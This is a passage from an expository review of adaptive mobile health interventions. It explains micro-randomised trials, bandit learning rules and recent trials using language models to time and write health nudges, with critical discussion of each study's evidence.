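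This is good evidence that adding a name does little, at least for these patients. It does not show that tailoring is useless, because every message was tailored to some extent and the trial could not compare them with generic ones. The system also did not use people's goals, work schedules or recent activity, which Atluri suggests may matter more. The team did not record whether people read the messages.

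### Several kinds of prompt

Many trials randomise among several active options. MiWaves, a trial of an app for reducing cannabis use, had six types of message as well as no message. The excursion effect then compares each option with a reference, usually doing nothing. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone opens the app, Lin and Qian define the effect of option k as

log( P(yes, if the app chooses k now) / P(yes, if it does nothing now) ),

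where both probabilities are for available people, and again average over the trial's earlier treatments. If 20% open the app after a certain message and 10% do so without one, the effect is log 2, or about 0.69. The estimator centres a separate indicator for each option, so it also tolerates a wrong background model.

A trial with more options collects less data on each. With seven equally likely options, each is selected at about one in seven decision points. The effects of two messages also usually differ less from each other than from the effect of sending no message. A trial large enough to show that messages work may therefore be too small to show which works best, so Lin and Qian provide a sample-size formula for comparing active options.

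The same approach works when a language model writes what people receive. Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, reported a trial in which 25 graduate students of psychotherapy practised by talking to patients simulated by a language model. After each session, the system assigned one of four review activities with equal probability. The activities differed in whether they included feedback from another language model, and in whether students reflected on the whole session or on particular things they had said.

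Over five weeks, the students completed 171 practice sessions and rated how much they had learned from the review in 91 of them. The average rating was 4.61 out of 7 when they reflected on the whole session without feedback. Combining AI feedback with reflection on particular remarks raised it by 1.29 points (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 2.29). Neither AI feedback alone nor reflection on particular remarks alone raised it significantly. In 17 reflections on particular remarks with feedback, students revised what they had said 15 times. They copied the model's suggestion in 5 of these revisions and combined it with their own words in 10.

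After the top-rated activity, students used fewer strong questions in their next session, according to an automatic classifier. Louie and colleagues suggest that students may have been trying other techniques. The result could also be due to chance, since Louie and colleagues made twelve comparisons, testing three activities against the reference on four skills.

The ratings are less reliable than the randomisation suggests. Students left almost half of the sessions unrated, and those who found a review useless may have been less likely to rate it. A software fault also hid the reflection questions after some sessions in the two whole-session activities. The main analysis counted those sessions as unavailable, although availability should be determined before randomisation.

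The system randomised whether students got AI feedback, but not what the feedback said. The probability of getting feedback was known, so the trial can estimate the average effect of the feedback this model wrote about these students' sessions. It cannot show which comments helped, and another model's feedback might have a different effect.

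## Rules that learn during use, 2015 to 2026

A micro-randomised trial mainly benefits the people who use the next version of the app. HeartSteps kept sending suggestions with the same probability until day 42, although the suggestions had probably stopped working by then. A learning rule changes its probabilities while people are using the app.

Early trials of these systems were small. In *Encouraging Physical Activity in Patients With Diabetes*, Yom-Tov, Feraru and colleagues (2017) sent text messages about walking to 27 inactive people with type 2 diabetes, using an algorithm that learned which messages to choose. By 2024, researchers at Google were testing a learning rule on thousands of Fitbit users.

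### The contextual bandit

A contextual bandit is an algorithm that chooses an option based on the current context and learns from the immediate reward. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler choosing among several machines has to spend money testing them to find out which pays best. In a walking app, the context consists of tailoring variables such as location and recent steps, and the reward is a measure of the proximal outcome.

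At each decision point, the algorithm reads the context, predicts the reward for each option and picks one. It then records the reward and adjusts its predictions, immediately or overnight.

An algorithm that always picks the option with the highest predicted reward doesn't work well. Suppose the first three prompts arrive just before long meetings. Their rewards are poor, so the algorithm stops sending prompts and never collects the data that would correct its mistake. It therefore needs some exploration, which means trying options that may not be the best, as well as exploitation, which means using the option that currently looks best.

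A simple method called epsilon-greedy usually picks the option that looks best and otherwise picks one at random. Thompson sampling, which the statistician William Thompson proposed in 1933, explores more when its estimates are less certain.

### One decision and one update

Thompson sampling needs a model of the reward. A common choice is the linear model

R = g(S)·α + A × f(S)·β + noise.

R is the reward, for example the logarithm of the number of steps in the next 30 minutes, and A is 1 if the app sends a prompt and 0 if it doesn't. The first term is a weighted sum of features that predict how much the person would walk without a prompt. f(S)·β is the benefit of a prompt in context S. If f(S) contains only a constant and an indicator for being at home, the benefit is β_1 away from home and β_1 + β_2 at home.

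These weights are unknown, so the algorithm keeps a probability distribution for them. Suppose that, in the current context, the benefit of a prompt has a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1, on a logarithmic scale where 0.1 is about 10% more steps. Thompson sampling draws one value from this distribution and sends a prompt if the value is positive. Zero is one standard deviation below the mean, so the chance of sending is about 0.84. If the designers limit probabilities to between 0.2 and 0.8, the app sends a prompt with probability 0.8 instead.

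With the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance would be only 0.58. The estimate is less certain, so the algorithm tries both options more evenly.

To see how the estimate changes, suppose for simplicity that the benefit is the same in every context and that the noise has a standard deviation of 1. In the first week, the person is available at 30 decision points and gets 24 prompts. Her log steps are on average 0.5 lower with a prompt than without, which corresponds to about 40% fewer steps. The standard error of this difference is 0.456. The update averages the old estimate and the new result, weighting each by one over its squared uncertainty:

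Weight of the old estimate: 1 / 0.1² = 100

Weight of the new result: 1 / 0.456² = 4.8

New mean: (100 × 0.1 − 4.8 × 0.5) / 104.8 = 0.073

New standard deviation: 1 / √104.8 = 0.098

The probability of sending a prompt is now 0.77. A very bad week has barely changed it, which is reasonable because a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. But good evidence also accumulates slowly. If prompts had no effect on this person, the app would typically still send them with a probability above 0.75 after 90 days, even if she had been available at all 450 decision points.

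### Why designers limit the probabilities

The second version of HeartSteps kept the probability of sending a suggestion between 0.1 and 0.8. One of the two reasons Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) give for such limits in *Personalized HeartSteps* is that people's responses to suggestions can change. Without a lower limit, an algorithm that calculates there is almost no chance that suggestions work will rarely send one, so it may not detect when they start working again.

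The other reason is that researchers want to analyse the data afterwards, for example to estimate causal excursion effects or evaluate a different rule, and these analyses need positivity. With limits of 0.2 and 0.8, no decision point gets a weight above five in a weighted analysis.

If a prompt helps every time, an upper limit of 0.8 on the probability of sending one means participants miss at least a fifth of the benefit. But the limit also keeps someone with five decision points a day to an average of at most four prompts.

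### What a regret bound promises

Theorists judge a bandit algorithm by its regret, which is the reward it loses while it learns, compared with always choosing the best option. After T decisions this is

Regret(T) = E[ Σ ( r(S_t, best option) − r(S_t, A_t) ) ],

where r is the average immediate reward and the sum covers all T decisions. Murphy's "regret" in the theory of treatment regimes was the loss from a single choice, and it included effects on later outcomes. The bandit version adds up immediate losses only.

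A regret bound is a proven upper limit on this loss. For standard versions of Thompson sampling with a linear reward model, the bound after T decisions is roughly C√T, where C depends on the noise and the number of features. The average loss per decision is at most about C/10 after 100 decisions and C/100 after 10,000, so in the long run the algorithm does almost as well as if it had known the best option from the start.

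The proof assumes that the linear model is correct, that the benefit of each option in a given context stays the same, and that the algorithm can settle on the best option. With an upper limit of 0.8, the algorithm can only approach the best rule within that limit.

A valid regret bound may be useless for a walking app. Suppose the better option adds 0.1 to the reward at each of 450 decision points. An algorithm can lose at most 45 in total, and √450 is about 21, so any bound with C above roughly 2 allows the worst possible performance. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, point out that an algorithm with a good bound can still perform very poorly early on, when it has little data. Nobody can calculate the regret in a real deployment either, because that requires knowing the best rule.

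An app can also have low regret and still send the wrong number of prompts. In the earlier example of morning and evening prompts, a bandit that learns the effects perfectly will send both, because each is better than sending nothing at that moment. It has no regret by its own measure, although the person would walk more with only the evening prompt.

### How HeartSteps V2 handled burden

Full reinforcement learning counts these delayed effects. It tries to maximise

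R_t + γR_(t+1) + γ²R_(t+2) + …,

where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts and the problem is a bandit again. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten decision points later, or two days later in HeartSteps, counts for about a third of its value. The algorithm is then doing a version of backward induction with estimates that it revises as it goes along.

This requires learning how each option affects the person's later states as well as the next half hour, and one person rarely provides enough data. The HeartSteps team therefore wanted a method between a bandit and full reinforcement learning. The second version of HeartSteps, a 90-day programme, used a bandit with a correction for burden.

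The correction depends on dosage, a measure of how many suggestions the person has had recently. At each decision point, the algorithm multiplies the old dosage by 0.95 and adds 1 if the app has sent any suggestion since the last decision point. A suggestion thus loses half its weight in just under three days. Dosage ends up at about 4 for someone who gets one suggestion a day and approaches 20 for someone who gets one at every decision point.

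Each night, the algorithm estimates how much another suggestion would reduce future reward at each level of dosage. It uses a deliberately simple model in which a suggestion affects the future only by raising the dosage, while location, weather and availability vary as if at random. The algorithm blends the result with an estimate from the first HeartSteps trial. The next day, it sends a suggestion only if the benefit it draws is greater than this reduction, rather than zero. In the worked example, a reduction of 0.05 would lower the chance of sending from 0.84 to 0.69, and a reduction of 0.1 would lower it to 0.5.

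Liao and colleagues also took the initial estimates of the benefit from the first trial. To protect the updates from errors in the background prediction, they used the same centring as in the analysis of micro-randomised trials.

The first eight pilot participants took on average 125 more steps in the half hour after a decision point than in their first week, when they wore the tracker without getting suggestions. There was no control group, so this is weak evidence. The pilot was more useful for finding faults in the algorithm. For one participant, the estimated benefit of suggestions fell below zero, but the algorithm still sent them with a probability of 0.2 to 0.4. Another participant responded well at first and got many suggestions, but when the response began to weaken, the algorithm took about six more days to start reducing the probability. The team began revising the algorithm because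 it reacted too slowly to the burden it was designed to prevent.

### DIAMANTE

*Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) compared messages chosen by a learning rule with messages chosen at random in DIAMANTE, a 24-week trial for people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. The researchers had planned for 276 participants but recruited 195, partly because the pandemic interrupted recruitment in clinics. They analysed data from 168.

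The control group got one text message a week asking about their mood. The other two groups also got daily messages with feedback on their steps and motivation, such as a reminder that walking can improve mood. The system chose these daily messages at random for one group and used Thompson sampling, starting without any data, for the other. There were 80 possible combinations of five kinds of feedback, four kinds of motivation (both counting the option of no message) and four times of day, and each person was in the trial for only 168 days.

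Daily step counts increased fastest in the group with learned messages, by 3.6 steps each day, or 606 steps (19%) over 24 weeks. The increase was significantly slower in both other groups. However, the fitted lines start at different levels.

| Group | Steps per day at the start | Gain over 24 weeks | Steps per day at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned messages | 3,197 | 606 | 3,803 |
| Random messages | 3,698 | 59 | 3,757 |
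| Weekly mood question | 3,480 | 136 | 3,616 |

At the end of the trial, the group with learned messages walked only 46 more steps a day than the group with random ones. Averaged over the whole trial, the learned-message group walked less than either of the other groups. The starting differences were not statistically significant and probably arose by chance, but a group that happens to start low tends to catch up whatever messages it gets. The analysis also allowed for differences in how much each person walked, but not in how each person's walking changed over time. Leaving out the second kind of difference usually makes a difference between trends look more certain than it is.

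The learned group also got more messages. The algorithm left out the motivational message on 9% of days, compared with 24% in the random group, and the feedback on 6% of days, compared with 20%. A fixed rule of always sending something might have done as well. The benefit was clearest among the 63 people from the clinics. Among the 105 recruited online, the trend in the learned group did not differ significantly from those in the other two groups. DIAMANTE is encouraging, but it provides less support for learning than it would seem from the 19% figure alone.

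### PEARL

PEARL was much larger and had better comparison groups. Lee, Hegde and colleagues randomised 13,463 American Fitbit users to four groups for 60 days in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (2025). One group got no messages. The other three got one message a day from the same bank of 155, so the number of messages could not explain any differences among those three.

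Each nudge had one of six themes, such as planning, the benefits of activity or the person's ability to be active, and arrived at either 6 a.m. or 3 p.m. In the random group, the theme and time were random. In the fixed group, a survey at the start measured each person's barriers to activity, and themes that addressed the larger barriers came up more often. This is roughly how an expert would design a just-in-time adaptive intervention, except that the rule didn't respond to anything that happened after the survey.

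In the fourth group, a contextual bandit chose among the 12 combinations of theme and time. Its reward was the change in steps from the person's usual level before the study, measured over the 24 hours after the nudge. Each night, the system used data from the whole group to update its predictions, which came from decision trees instead of a linear model. The epsilon-greedy algorithm followed its best prediction 70% or 80% of the time. Otherwise it picked one of the 12 combinations at random, so each unfavoured combination had only about a 2% chance of being chosen.

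The table shows the differences in how much each group's daily steps changed from the month before the study.

| Comparison | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned vs no nudges | +296 (p = 0.0002) | +210 (p = 0.01) |
| Learned vs random | +218 (p = 0.005) | +147 (adjusted p = 0.195) |
| Learned vs fixed | +238 (p = 0.002) | +135 (adjusted p = 0.195) |
| Random vs no nudges | +78 (p = 0.33) | +63 (adjusted p = 0.60) |
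| Fixed vs random | −20 (p = 0.80) | +12 (adjusted p = 0.88) |

The primary endpoint was the change at two months. Lee and colleagues had named four primary comparisons, the ones with adjusted p-values, and none was significant. The gain of 210 steps over no nudges was a secondary result, not corrected for multiple comparisons. In the abstract of the version that the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* accepted in August 2026, they report this gain but not the two-month comparisons with random and fixed nudges.

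At two months, the 95% confidence interval for learned versus fixed nudges runs from about 25 fewer steps to 295 more, which includes both zero and the one-month estimate. The trial gives fairly good evidence that learned nudges did better in the first month, but it doesn't establish whether they still did in the second.

In the other groups, randomly sent nudges written by behavioural scientists had no detectable effect on steps, and choosing the nudges with a survey based on behavioural theory didn't help. One reason may be that users disliked nudges about their physical surroundings, which the survey rule often selected. Their comments suggest these nudges wrongly assumed there were stairs or pavements nearby. The algorithm could detect that such nudges didn't work, while the fixed rule kept sending them.

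It is less clear whether the algorithm personalised much. It sent more nudges about ability than the random group got, and more of them in the afternoon. These may have worked better for most people, in which case a fixed rule that sent everyone ability nudges in the afternoon would have achieved much of the gain, but PEARL had no group that was given this rule.

### Who was missing from the PEARL analysis

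The analysis included only 7,711 participants, or 57% of those randomised, though the paper gives the figure as 68%. Some of the others had reported walking fewer than 8,000 steps a day, but their trackers showed more. Excluding them does not bias the comparison, because the researchers measured those steps before the nudges began.

The other requirement was at least seven days with 500 or more steps in the month before the study and in each of the two months during it. This is more worrying because the nudges may affect whether someone keeps wearing a tracker, so the requirement can make the groups different even though randomisation had made them alike. The analysis included 55% of the people who got no nudges, 57% of the random group and 59% of each of the fixed and learned groups. People without nudges were also more likely to withdraw, perhaps because they had worked out that they were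 in the control group.

The trial underestimates the effect of nudges if the people who left the control group were mostly losing interest in exercise, because those who remained were unusually active. It overestimates the effect if those who left were mostly active people who saw no point in an app that did nothing. The comparison between learned and fixed nudges is more reliable because the same share of both groups stayed in, although the people who stayed could still differ between the groups.

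The sample was also 86% female, and all participants already had a Fitbit. The final survey adds little evidence because only 28% of participants completed it. Control participants never received a nudge, but 49% of those who answered the survey said they would recommend the nudges to friends or family.

### An automated programme and human coaches

In *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025) tested whether an automated programme could replace coaches. They randomised 368 adults with prediabetes and excess weight to be referred to either the automated programme or human coaching for a year. The automated programme consisted of an app and a wireless scale. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025), it used reinforcement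 learning to personalise its notifications.

Participants succeeded if they kept their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, below the level for diabetes and met one of three targets: losing at least 5% of their weight, losing at least 4% and being active enough, or lowering their HbA1c by at least 0.2 percentage points. The review *Artificial intelligence in obesity management* reports that 31.7% succeeded with the app and 31.9% with coaches. The lower confidence limit for the difference was −8.2 percentage points, within the margin the researchers had decided to accept.

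More people started the automated programme than the coached one (93.4% compared with 82.7%). If nobody succeeded without starting, the success rate among those who started was about 34% with the app and 39% with coaches. The app may therefore have had a slightly weaker effect, offset by being easier to start. The overall result is the relevant one for a health service that refers patients.

The trial provides no evidence about the learning rule, because the two programmes differed in almost everything. An app with the same lessons and the same scale but fixed notifications might have done equally well.

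### Learning from one person or from everyone

PEARL's algorithm learned from everyone in its group, while HeartSteps V2's started from the results of an earlier trial and then learned from each person's data separately. The algorithm in StayWell, a texting programme for anxiety and depression, used neither pooled data nor earlier trial results. It fitted a separate regression for each person, with mood ratings as the reward. In *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,121 adults who got messages chosen by the algorithm, messages chosen at random or only a daily question about their mood.

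Symptoms improved in all three groups. On a depression questionnaire with a maximum of 24 points, scores fell by 3.1 with learned messages, 2.5 with random ones and 2.7 with only the mood question. These differences were not significant (p = 0.23). The results for anxiety were closer to significance (p = 0.053). The team excluded 97 people in the learned group from the analysis because a coding error had kept them from getting the messages the algorithm chose.

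The algorithm had seven types of message (including no message) and three times of day to choose from, but only 60 days to learn. It seems to have learned very little. Nobody in the learned group got more than 18 messages of any one type, which was also the maximum in the random group. If the algorithm had discovered what worked for someone, it should have sent that person the same type much more often. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues suggest that an algorithm that learned from the whole group might have done better. Alternatively, the types of message may have hardly differed in their effects, leaving little to learn.

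Pooling means combining data across people. If 1,000 people each supply one day of data, an algorithm can learn in a day what would take years to learn from one person, provided that people respond alike. To the extent that they respond differently, the algorithm gives everyone what suits the average person.

Partial pooling starts with the average across people and moves towards the individual as their data accumulate. In the worked example, suppose the starting estimate of 0.1 is the average benefit, and individual benefits vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.1. The person's own data would then determine less than 5% of her estimate after a week and about 42% after 90 days. In a short programme, an estimate that looks personalised would still mostly reflect the average.

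### Simulation before deployment

Designers also have to choose the features, the discount rate, the limits and how much to pool. Changing any of these during a trial would make the results hard to interpret or repeat, so it helps to test the options on simulated people first.

Liao and colleagues tested their algorithm for HeartSteps V2 in simulation. They used data from the first HeartSteps trial to model how each of its 37 participants responded to suggestions, then ran their algorithm and an ordinary Thompson sampling bandit 96 times on each simulated participant. Total reward was higher with their algorithm for 29 of the 37. The average advantage was about 30 over 450 decision points, or roughly 7% more steps at each decision point.

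Gazi and colleagues developed this practice into a framework called JITAI-Twins. A JITAI-Twin is a model of the group of people who will use the next version of an app, whereas a "digital twin" in medicine is usually a model of one patient. The team tests candidate algorithms on the model, deploys the best one, and uses the new data to improve the model before the following version.

But the next version of an intervention usually differs from the last, as it did for HeartSteps. The team had no earlier data on app engagement, for example, so it had to make assumptions about its effect. Gazi and colleagues recommend repeating simulations under different assumptions to see whether the same algorithm still performs best.

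The first trial also lasted only 42 days and the new programme lasted 90, so Liao and colleagues filled the remaining days of each simulation with randomly chosen days from the first 42. They also built the effect of dosage into the simulated people, which favours an algorithm that takes dosage into account. Simulations like these can expose an algorithm that learns too slowly or sends far too many prompts. They are less useful for predicting how people will feel about the app in month three, because nobody has data on that yet.

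### Analysing the data afterwards

A learning rule makes its own data harder to analyse. Suppose each try of an option gives +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its true average effect is zero. An algorithm tries it once, drops it after a −1, and tries it once more after a +1. Half the time, the recorded average is −1. Otherwise it is 1 or 0, depending on the second try, and averages 0.5. Over many repetitions, the recorded average is therefore −0.25. It is too low because a second try can offset a lucky first result, but the algorithm stops collecting data after an unlucky one.

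Weighting by the known probabilities removes this bias, but only if the algorithm never drops an option completely, which is another reason for the limits in HeartSteps V2. An algorithm that does as much as possible for its participants will collect little data on the options that look worse, so helping the people in a trial conflicts with learning for those who come later.

Pooling also violates the assumption in standard analyses that participants are independent, because one person's response to a nudge influences which nudge another person gets the next day. Gazi, Guo and colleagues describe recent work showing that valid analysis is still possible if the probabilities of sending a nudge change smoothly with the data, although the margins of error are wider than usual. If the reward model is incorrect, epsilon-greedy or Thompson sampling may not settle on a single rule even with unlimited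 participants, so two runs of the same trial could end with different rules.

This affects how much one can conclude from PEARL. Its epsilon-greedy algorithm pooled data from everyone in its group, but the published standard errors do not appear to allow for the resulting dependence. All 1,993 people in the analysis who got learned nudges got them from a single run of the algorithm. Their results are good evidence about the nudges that this run happened to choose, but it is unknown how much another run would differ. Finding out would require running several copies of the algorithm on separate groups of participants.

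## Language models as the decision-maker, 2023 to 2026

The learning rules in HeartSteps V2, PEARL and StayWell could change how often they sent each kind of message, but people had written the messages and selected the variables the rules could use. A language model can work without prewritten messages or preselected variables. Given a description of a person and her day, it can judge whether this is a good moment for support and then write the message.

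In *The Last JITAI?*, Haag, Kumar and colleagues (2024) proposed that a language model could replace the decision rule of a just-in-time adaptive intervention and add custom-written content to its intervention options. They were the first to test this. Their study appeared at a human-computer interaction conference in 2025, but the GPT-4 responses they analysed were generated in June 2023.

### What changes in each component

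| Component | Fixed rule in the walking app | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring variables | Recent steps, driving, earlier prompts | Anything that fits into a written description, including what the participant writes |
| Decision rule | Five conditions that must all hold | The model's judgement, guided by written instructions |
| Intervention options | Suggest a ten-minute walk, or do nothing | Any message the model might compose, or nothing |
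| Decision points | Five fixed times a day | Usually still fixed |
| Proximal outcome | Steps in the next 30 minutes | The same |
| Distal outcome | Active minutes per week at the end of the programme | The same |

Language models change the tailoring variables most. Suppose a participant writes to the walking app at breakfast that her knee is sore and she has meetings until two. The app's rule has no condition for either, so at 12:30 it suggests a ten-minute walk. Designers could add a question about pain and a check of her calendar, but they would have to think of both in advance, and she would have to answer the question every day. A language model can use her message as written, without either addition.

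Language models also handle missing data more easily. If she leaves her phone on her desk, a rule that needs her step count fails unless somebody has written a fallback, but a model can use the time of day and what she wrote that morning. The model still cannot recover the missing information, so even a thoughtful message may reach her while she is driving if nothing in the input shows that she is.

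A language model still fits the definition of a decision rule, since it takes in a history and returns an option, partly at random, but the rule is harder to describe. The model's instructions may be only to send a message if the moment seems right. In that case nobody has chosen a cutoff or can look up which moments will lead the model to send a message. This makes bad decisions harder to correct and weakens the statistical guarantees of the older methods.

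A model could suggest an intervention such as stretches that the participant can do sitting down. It could also suggest one that hurts her knee, which someone writing a fixed list would have had a chance to rule out.

Decision points change less. A model runs only when other software starts it, and running a large one every minute would be slow and expensive. An agent could schedule its own next check, but in studies so far, researchers or participants have mostly chosen the times.

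People still have to choose the outcomes, and using a language model doesn't establish how the proximal outcome affects the distal one in a particular programme. The model can withhold another prompt because it has already sent one, but it has no estimate of how much one prompt weakens the effect of the next unless someone has measured this.

### The case against rules and learning algorithms

Haag and colleagues argue that rule-based systems become unmanageable as designers add variables. Each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of situations a rule might have to distinguish, so ten variables give 1,024 situations and twenty give more than a million. Designers avoid writing a million rules by grouping situations, as the walking app does when it treats every hour at a desk alike. They also lack good models of how activity depends on context, so they need expensive studies, such as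 micro-randomised trials, to find out which distinctions matter.

A language model makes it easy to use twenty variables, but it doesn't supply the missing model of behaviour. Its judgement comes from what people have written about exercise, tiredness and bad weather, which may be a poor guide to what gets someone walking even if it is a good guide to what seems considerate. Experts can get this wrong too. The HeartSteps team misjudged when its suggestions would work best.

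Learning algorithms can discover such things, but they begin with little or no data. Haag and colleagues worry that badly timed messages will annoy people into abandoning an app before the algorithm has learned anything. StayWell's algorithm seems to have learned very little even in 60 days. A language model can write a sensible message on the first day, but it doesn't automatically improve after that. Designers have to feed the results of earlier messages back to it, and one person's step counts are as noisy for a language model as for a bandit.

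Fixed messages also become repetitive, and Haag and colleagues argue that this undermines the impression of personal support. This is plausible, but no feature of the messages in VALENTINE had a consistent effect on walking, so varying the wording alone may not help much.

### GPT-4 compared with laypeople and health professionals

Haag and colleagues invented three cardiac rehabilitation patients, whose heart risk ranged from fairly low to fairly high, and described five situations for each. In one situation, a patient called Emily had spent Thursday evening knitting in front of the television and barely left her chair. The task was to decide whether an app should contact the patient and, if so, to write a notification of up to 75 characters and a slightly longer message.

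Ten laypeople and ten health professionals, most of them exercise physiologists, each responded to all 15 situations. The researchers gave GPT-4 the same instructions in ten separate chats, for a total of 450 responses. Another 27 laypeople and 11 health professionals then rated the responses from 1 to 7 without knowing where they came from. The table averages the two groups of raters.

| Rating | GPT-4 | Health professionals | Laypeople |
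|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate in the situation | 5.46 | 4.59 | 4.58 |
| Engaging | 6.01 | 4.67 | 4.59 |
| Likely to be effective | 5.96 | 4.71 | 4.66 |
| Professional | 5.92 | 4.80 | 4.78 |

Both groups of raters rated GPT-4 highest on every scale. In their comments, they also flagged potentially harmful advice less often for GPT-4 (3%) than for the professionals (11%), although GPT-4 once suggested a light walk to a patient recovering from a cold.

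These results are better evidence about how well GPT-4 writes messages than about how well it decides whether and when to send them. Its lead was smallest on appropriateness, the scale that most directly concerns whether to send anything. Lay raters complained about timing 24 times each for GPT-4 and the professionals, so GPT-4 may have been no better at picking the moment. Fewer of the complaints about GPT-4 mentioned annoyance or other bad feelings (6 compared with 10), perhaps because a friendly message makes bad timing easier to forgive.

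The researchers did not send these messages to anyone in daily life or measure anyone's behaviour. They also did not compare GPT-4 with the systems it would replace, such as a rule-based app or a learning algorithm. Health professionals do not normally write phone notifications, so outperforming them is less impressive than it sounds.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the researchers did not try to improve its instructions. Current models can also call tools, consult notes on earlier exchanges and check a person's data before they answer. The 2023 ratings therefore probably underestimate how well a language model could do this task today. Even with a newer model, though, ratings would not be evidence about walking.

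### An agent that looks things up

Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2026), in *PULSE*, built an agent to estimate when cancer survivors might want emotional support and be free to receive it. They used data from an earlier five-week study in which participants' phones recorded movement, location and screen use. Three times a day, participants were asked to write a short diary entry and say whether they wanted to regulate their emotions and whether they were available for support. The agent used the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to predict these answers for 4,112 completed entries from 50 people.

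Diary text is informative, but people may skip the diary just when they need support. The phone's sensors keep recording, but the same reading means different things for different people. Using a phone at two in the morning may be routine for one person and a sign of trouble for another.

The agent begins with a profile of the person, notes on earlier entries and, in some tests, the current diary text. It can then call eight tools, which return:

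- a summary of the day
- a timeline of the day
- totals from one sensor over a chosen period
- individual events, such as screen unlocks
- a comparison with the person's usual level at that time of day
- her recent answers about wanting and being available for support
- her most similar earlier days
- similar cases from other participants, with their answers.

After each result, the agent decides whether to look up something else or make its prediction. For example, if the summary shows two hours of screen use after midnight, the agent can check how unusual this is for her, then look for similar nights and see whether she wanted support afterwards. Ordinary code does the counting and averaging, because language models can be unreliable with tables of numbers. Most predictions took 30 to 90 seconds.

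Wang and colleagues compared the agent with a simpler system, in which the same model received a fixed summary and answered in a single call. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of "yes" moments and the share of "no" moments that the system recognises. Guessing gives 0.5.

| System | Wants to regulate emotions | Available for support |
|---|---|---|
| Single call, without the current diary | 0.507 | 0.542 |
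| Agent, without the current diary | 0.651 | 0.713 |
| Single call, with the current diary | 0.655 | 0.552 |
| Agent, with the current diary | 0.743 | 0.722 |

The diary helped the agent predict whether people wanted to regulate their emotions, but made almost no difference to its predictions of whether they were available. An app could therefore estimate availability about as well without asking people to write anything.

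The agent may have outperformed the single call because its tools gave it extra information, such as comparisons with the person's usual behaviour, rather than because it could choose what to look up. Its investigations were also fairly uniform. With the diary, it used the same three tools in 99.7% of predictions, one of which its instructions required, and four of the others in fewer than 15% each. A much cheaper text classifier, trained on about 16,000 entries from other participants, reached 0.68 for wanting to regulate emotions, but only 0.60 for availability.

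An accuracy of 0.743 would still lead to many unwanted messages. Suppose someone wants support at 30 moments out of 100, and the agent is right 74.3% of the time whether she wants it or not. It would message her at 22 of those 30 moments and at 18 of the other 70, so almost half of its messages would be unwanted.

An app could limit its actions to times when the agent reports high confidence. Balanced accuracy was 0.92 for predictions with a confidence of at least 0.85, but there were only 348 of these, or about seven per person in five weeks.

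Wang and colleagues did not test what happens when an app acts on these predictions, and they suggest a micro-randomised trial or a similar design to find out. All the predictions were for moments when people had completed a diary entry, so the agent's accuracy when people skip the diary is unknown. Someone who wants to feel better and has time to talk may gain nothing from a message, just as the participants likely to do worst in the walking programme are not necessarily the ones coaching would help.

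### Saving electricity and hot water

Some of the best evidence that generated messages can change behaviour comes from a trial in student dormitories. In *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) randomised 233 students in Beijing to one of three kinds of weekly message for five weeks in the winter of 2024–25. One group got a text report on their electricity and hot-water use, and another got the same report as an image. The third got the image plus suggestions from a language model, which set each suggestion in an everyday situation and estimated what it would save.

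Each week, the model used the student's profile, recent consumption, earlier suggestions and any comments the student had made on them. It combined suggestions it generated with advice from a library the researchers had built from 3,219 public documents.

| Weekly message | Electricity saved | Hot water saved |
|---|---|---|
| Text report | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Image report | 16.0% | 11.5% |
| Image report and generated suggestions | 32.4% | 14.1% |

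The fairest comparison is between the two groups that got the image report, because they differed only in the suggestions. The suggestions reduced electricity use by a further 0.49 kWh per room per day (p = 0.023), and the effect showed no sign of fading over the five weeks. For hot water, the difference between these groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.63). Li and colleagues think the results differ because turning off an unused light doesn't reduce comfort, while taking a shorter shower does. If they are right, suggestions may also be less effective at getting people to walk more, since that can be uncomfortable too.

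The trial does not show that a language model was necessary. The comparison groups got no suggestions, and a fixed list of good tips from the same library might have saved just as much electricity. The data also have weaknesses. Students sent in their own meter readings, and the electricity analysis covers only 169 students because the others had too many missing or invalid entries. But the analysis excluded a similar share of each group, so the exclusions probably don't explain the result.

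The model cost about US$8 per student and saved about US$2 in utility bills, though models have since become much cheaper.

### A coach inside an activity app

*Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger comparison. In May and June 2025, 54 adults spent four weeks with an app that had weekly plans, reminders and a lock-screen picture of a garden that grew as they completed activities. For 26 of them, the app also included Beebo, a cartoon bee coach that used GPT-4o. Beebo asked about their goals and obstacles, planned each week with them, rescheduled activities on request and wrote the notifications. The other 28 made their plans from a menu and got template notifications on the same schedule.

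Both groups became more active, averaging 1,680 more steps a day than in the three months before the study. The app may not have caused the increase, because there was no group without it, and the participants were paid volunteers who wanted to exercise more.

Beebo did not appear to add to the increase. The estimated gain in daily steps was 692 smaller with Beebo than without it (standard error 432), which is compatible with anything from a large disadvantage to a small advantage. The group with Beebo seemed to keep up its activity better from week to week, but that could also be chance. The share of people who were active for at least 150 minutes a week rose from 31% to 74% with Beebo and from 41% to 71% without it, but in groups this small, a few people account for the difference between the two increases.

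The two groups differed more in how they thought about their activity. On a five-point scale, people's belief that their current activity level was good for their health rose by 1.2 points with Beebo and 0.8 without it. Satisfaction with their activity level rose by 1.4 points with Beebo and 1.0 without it. Confidence in their ability to exercise did not change in either group. The researchers asked many such questions and chose not to test the answers for statistical significance, so another study needs to confirm the change in mindset.

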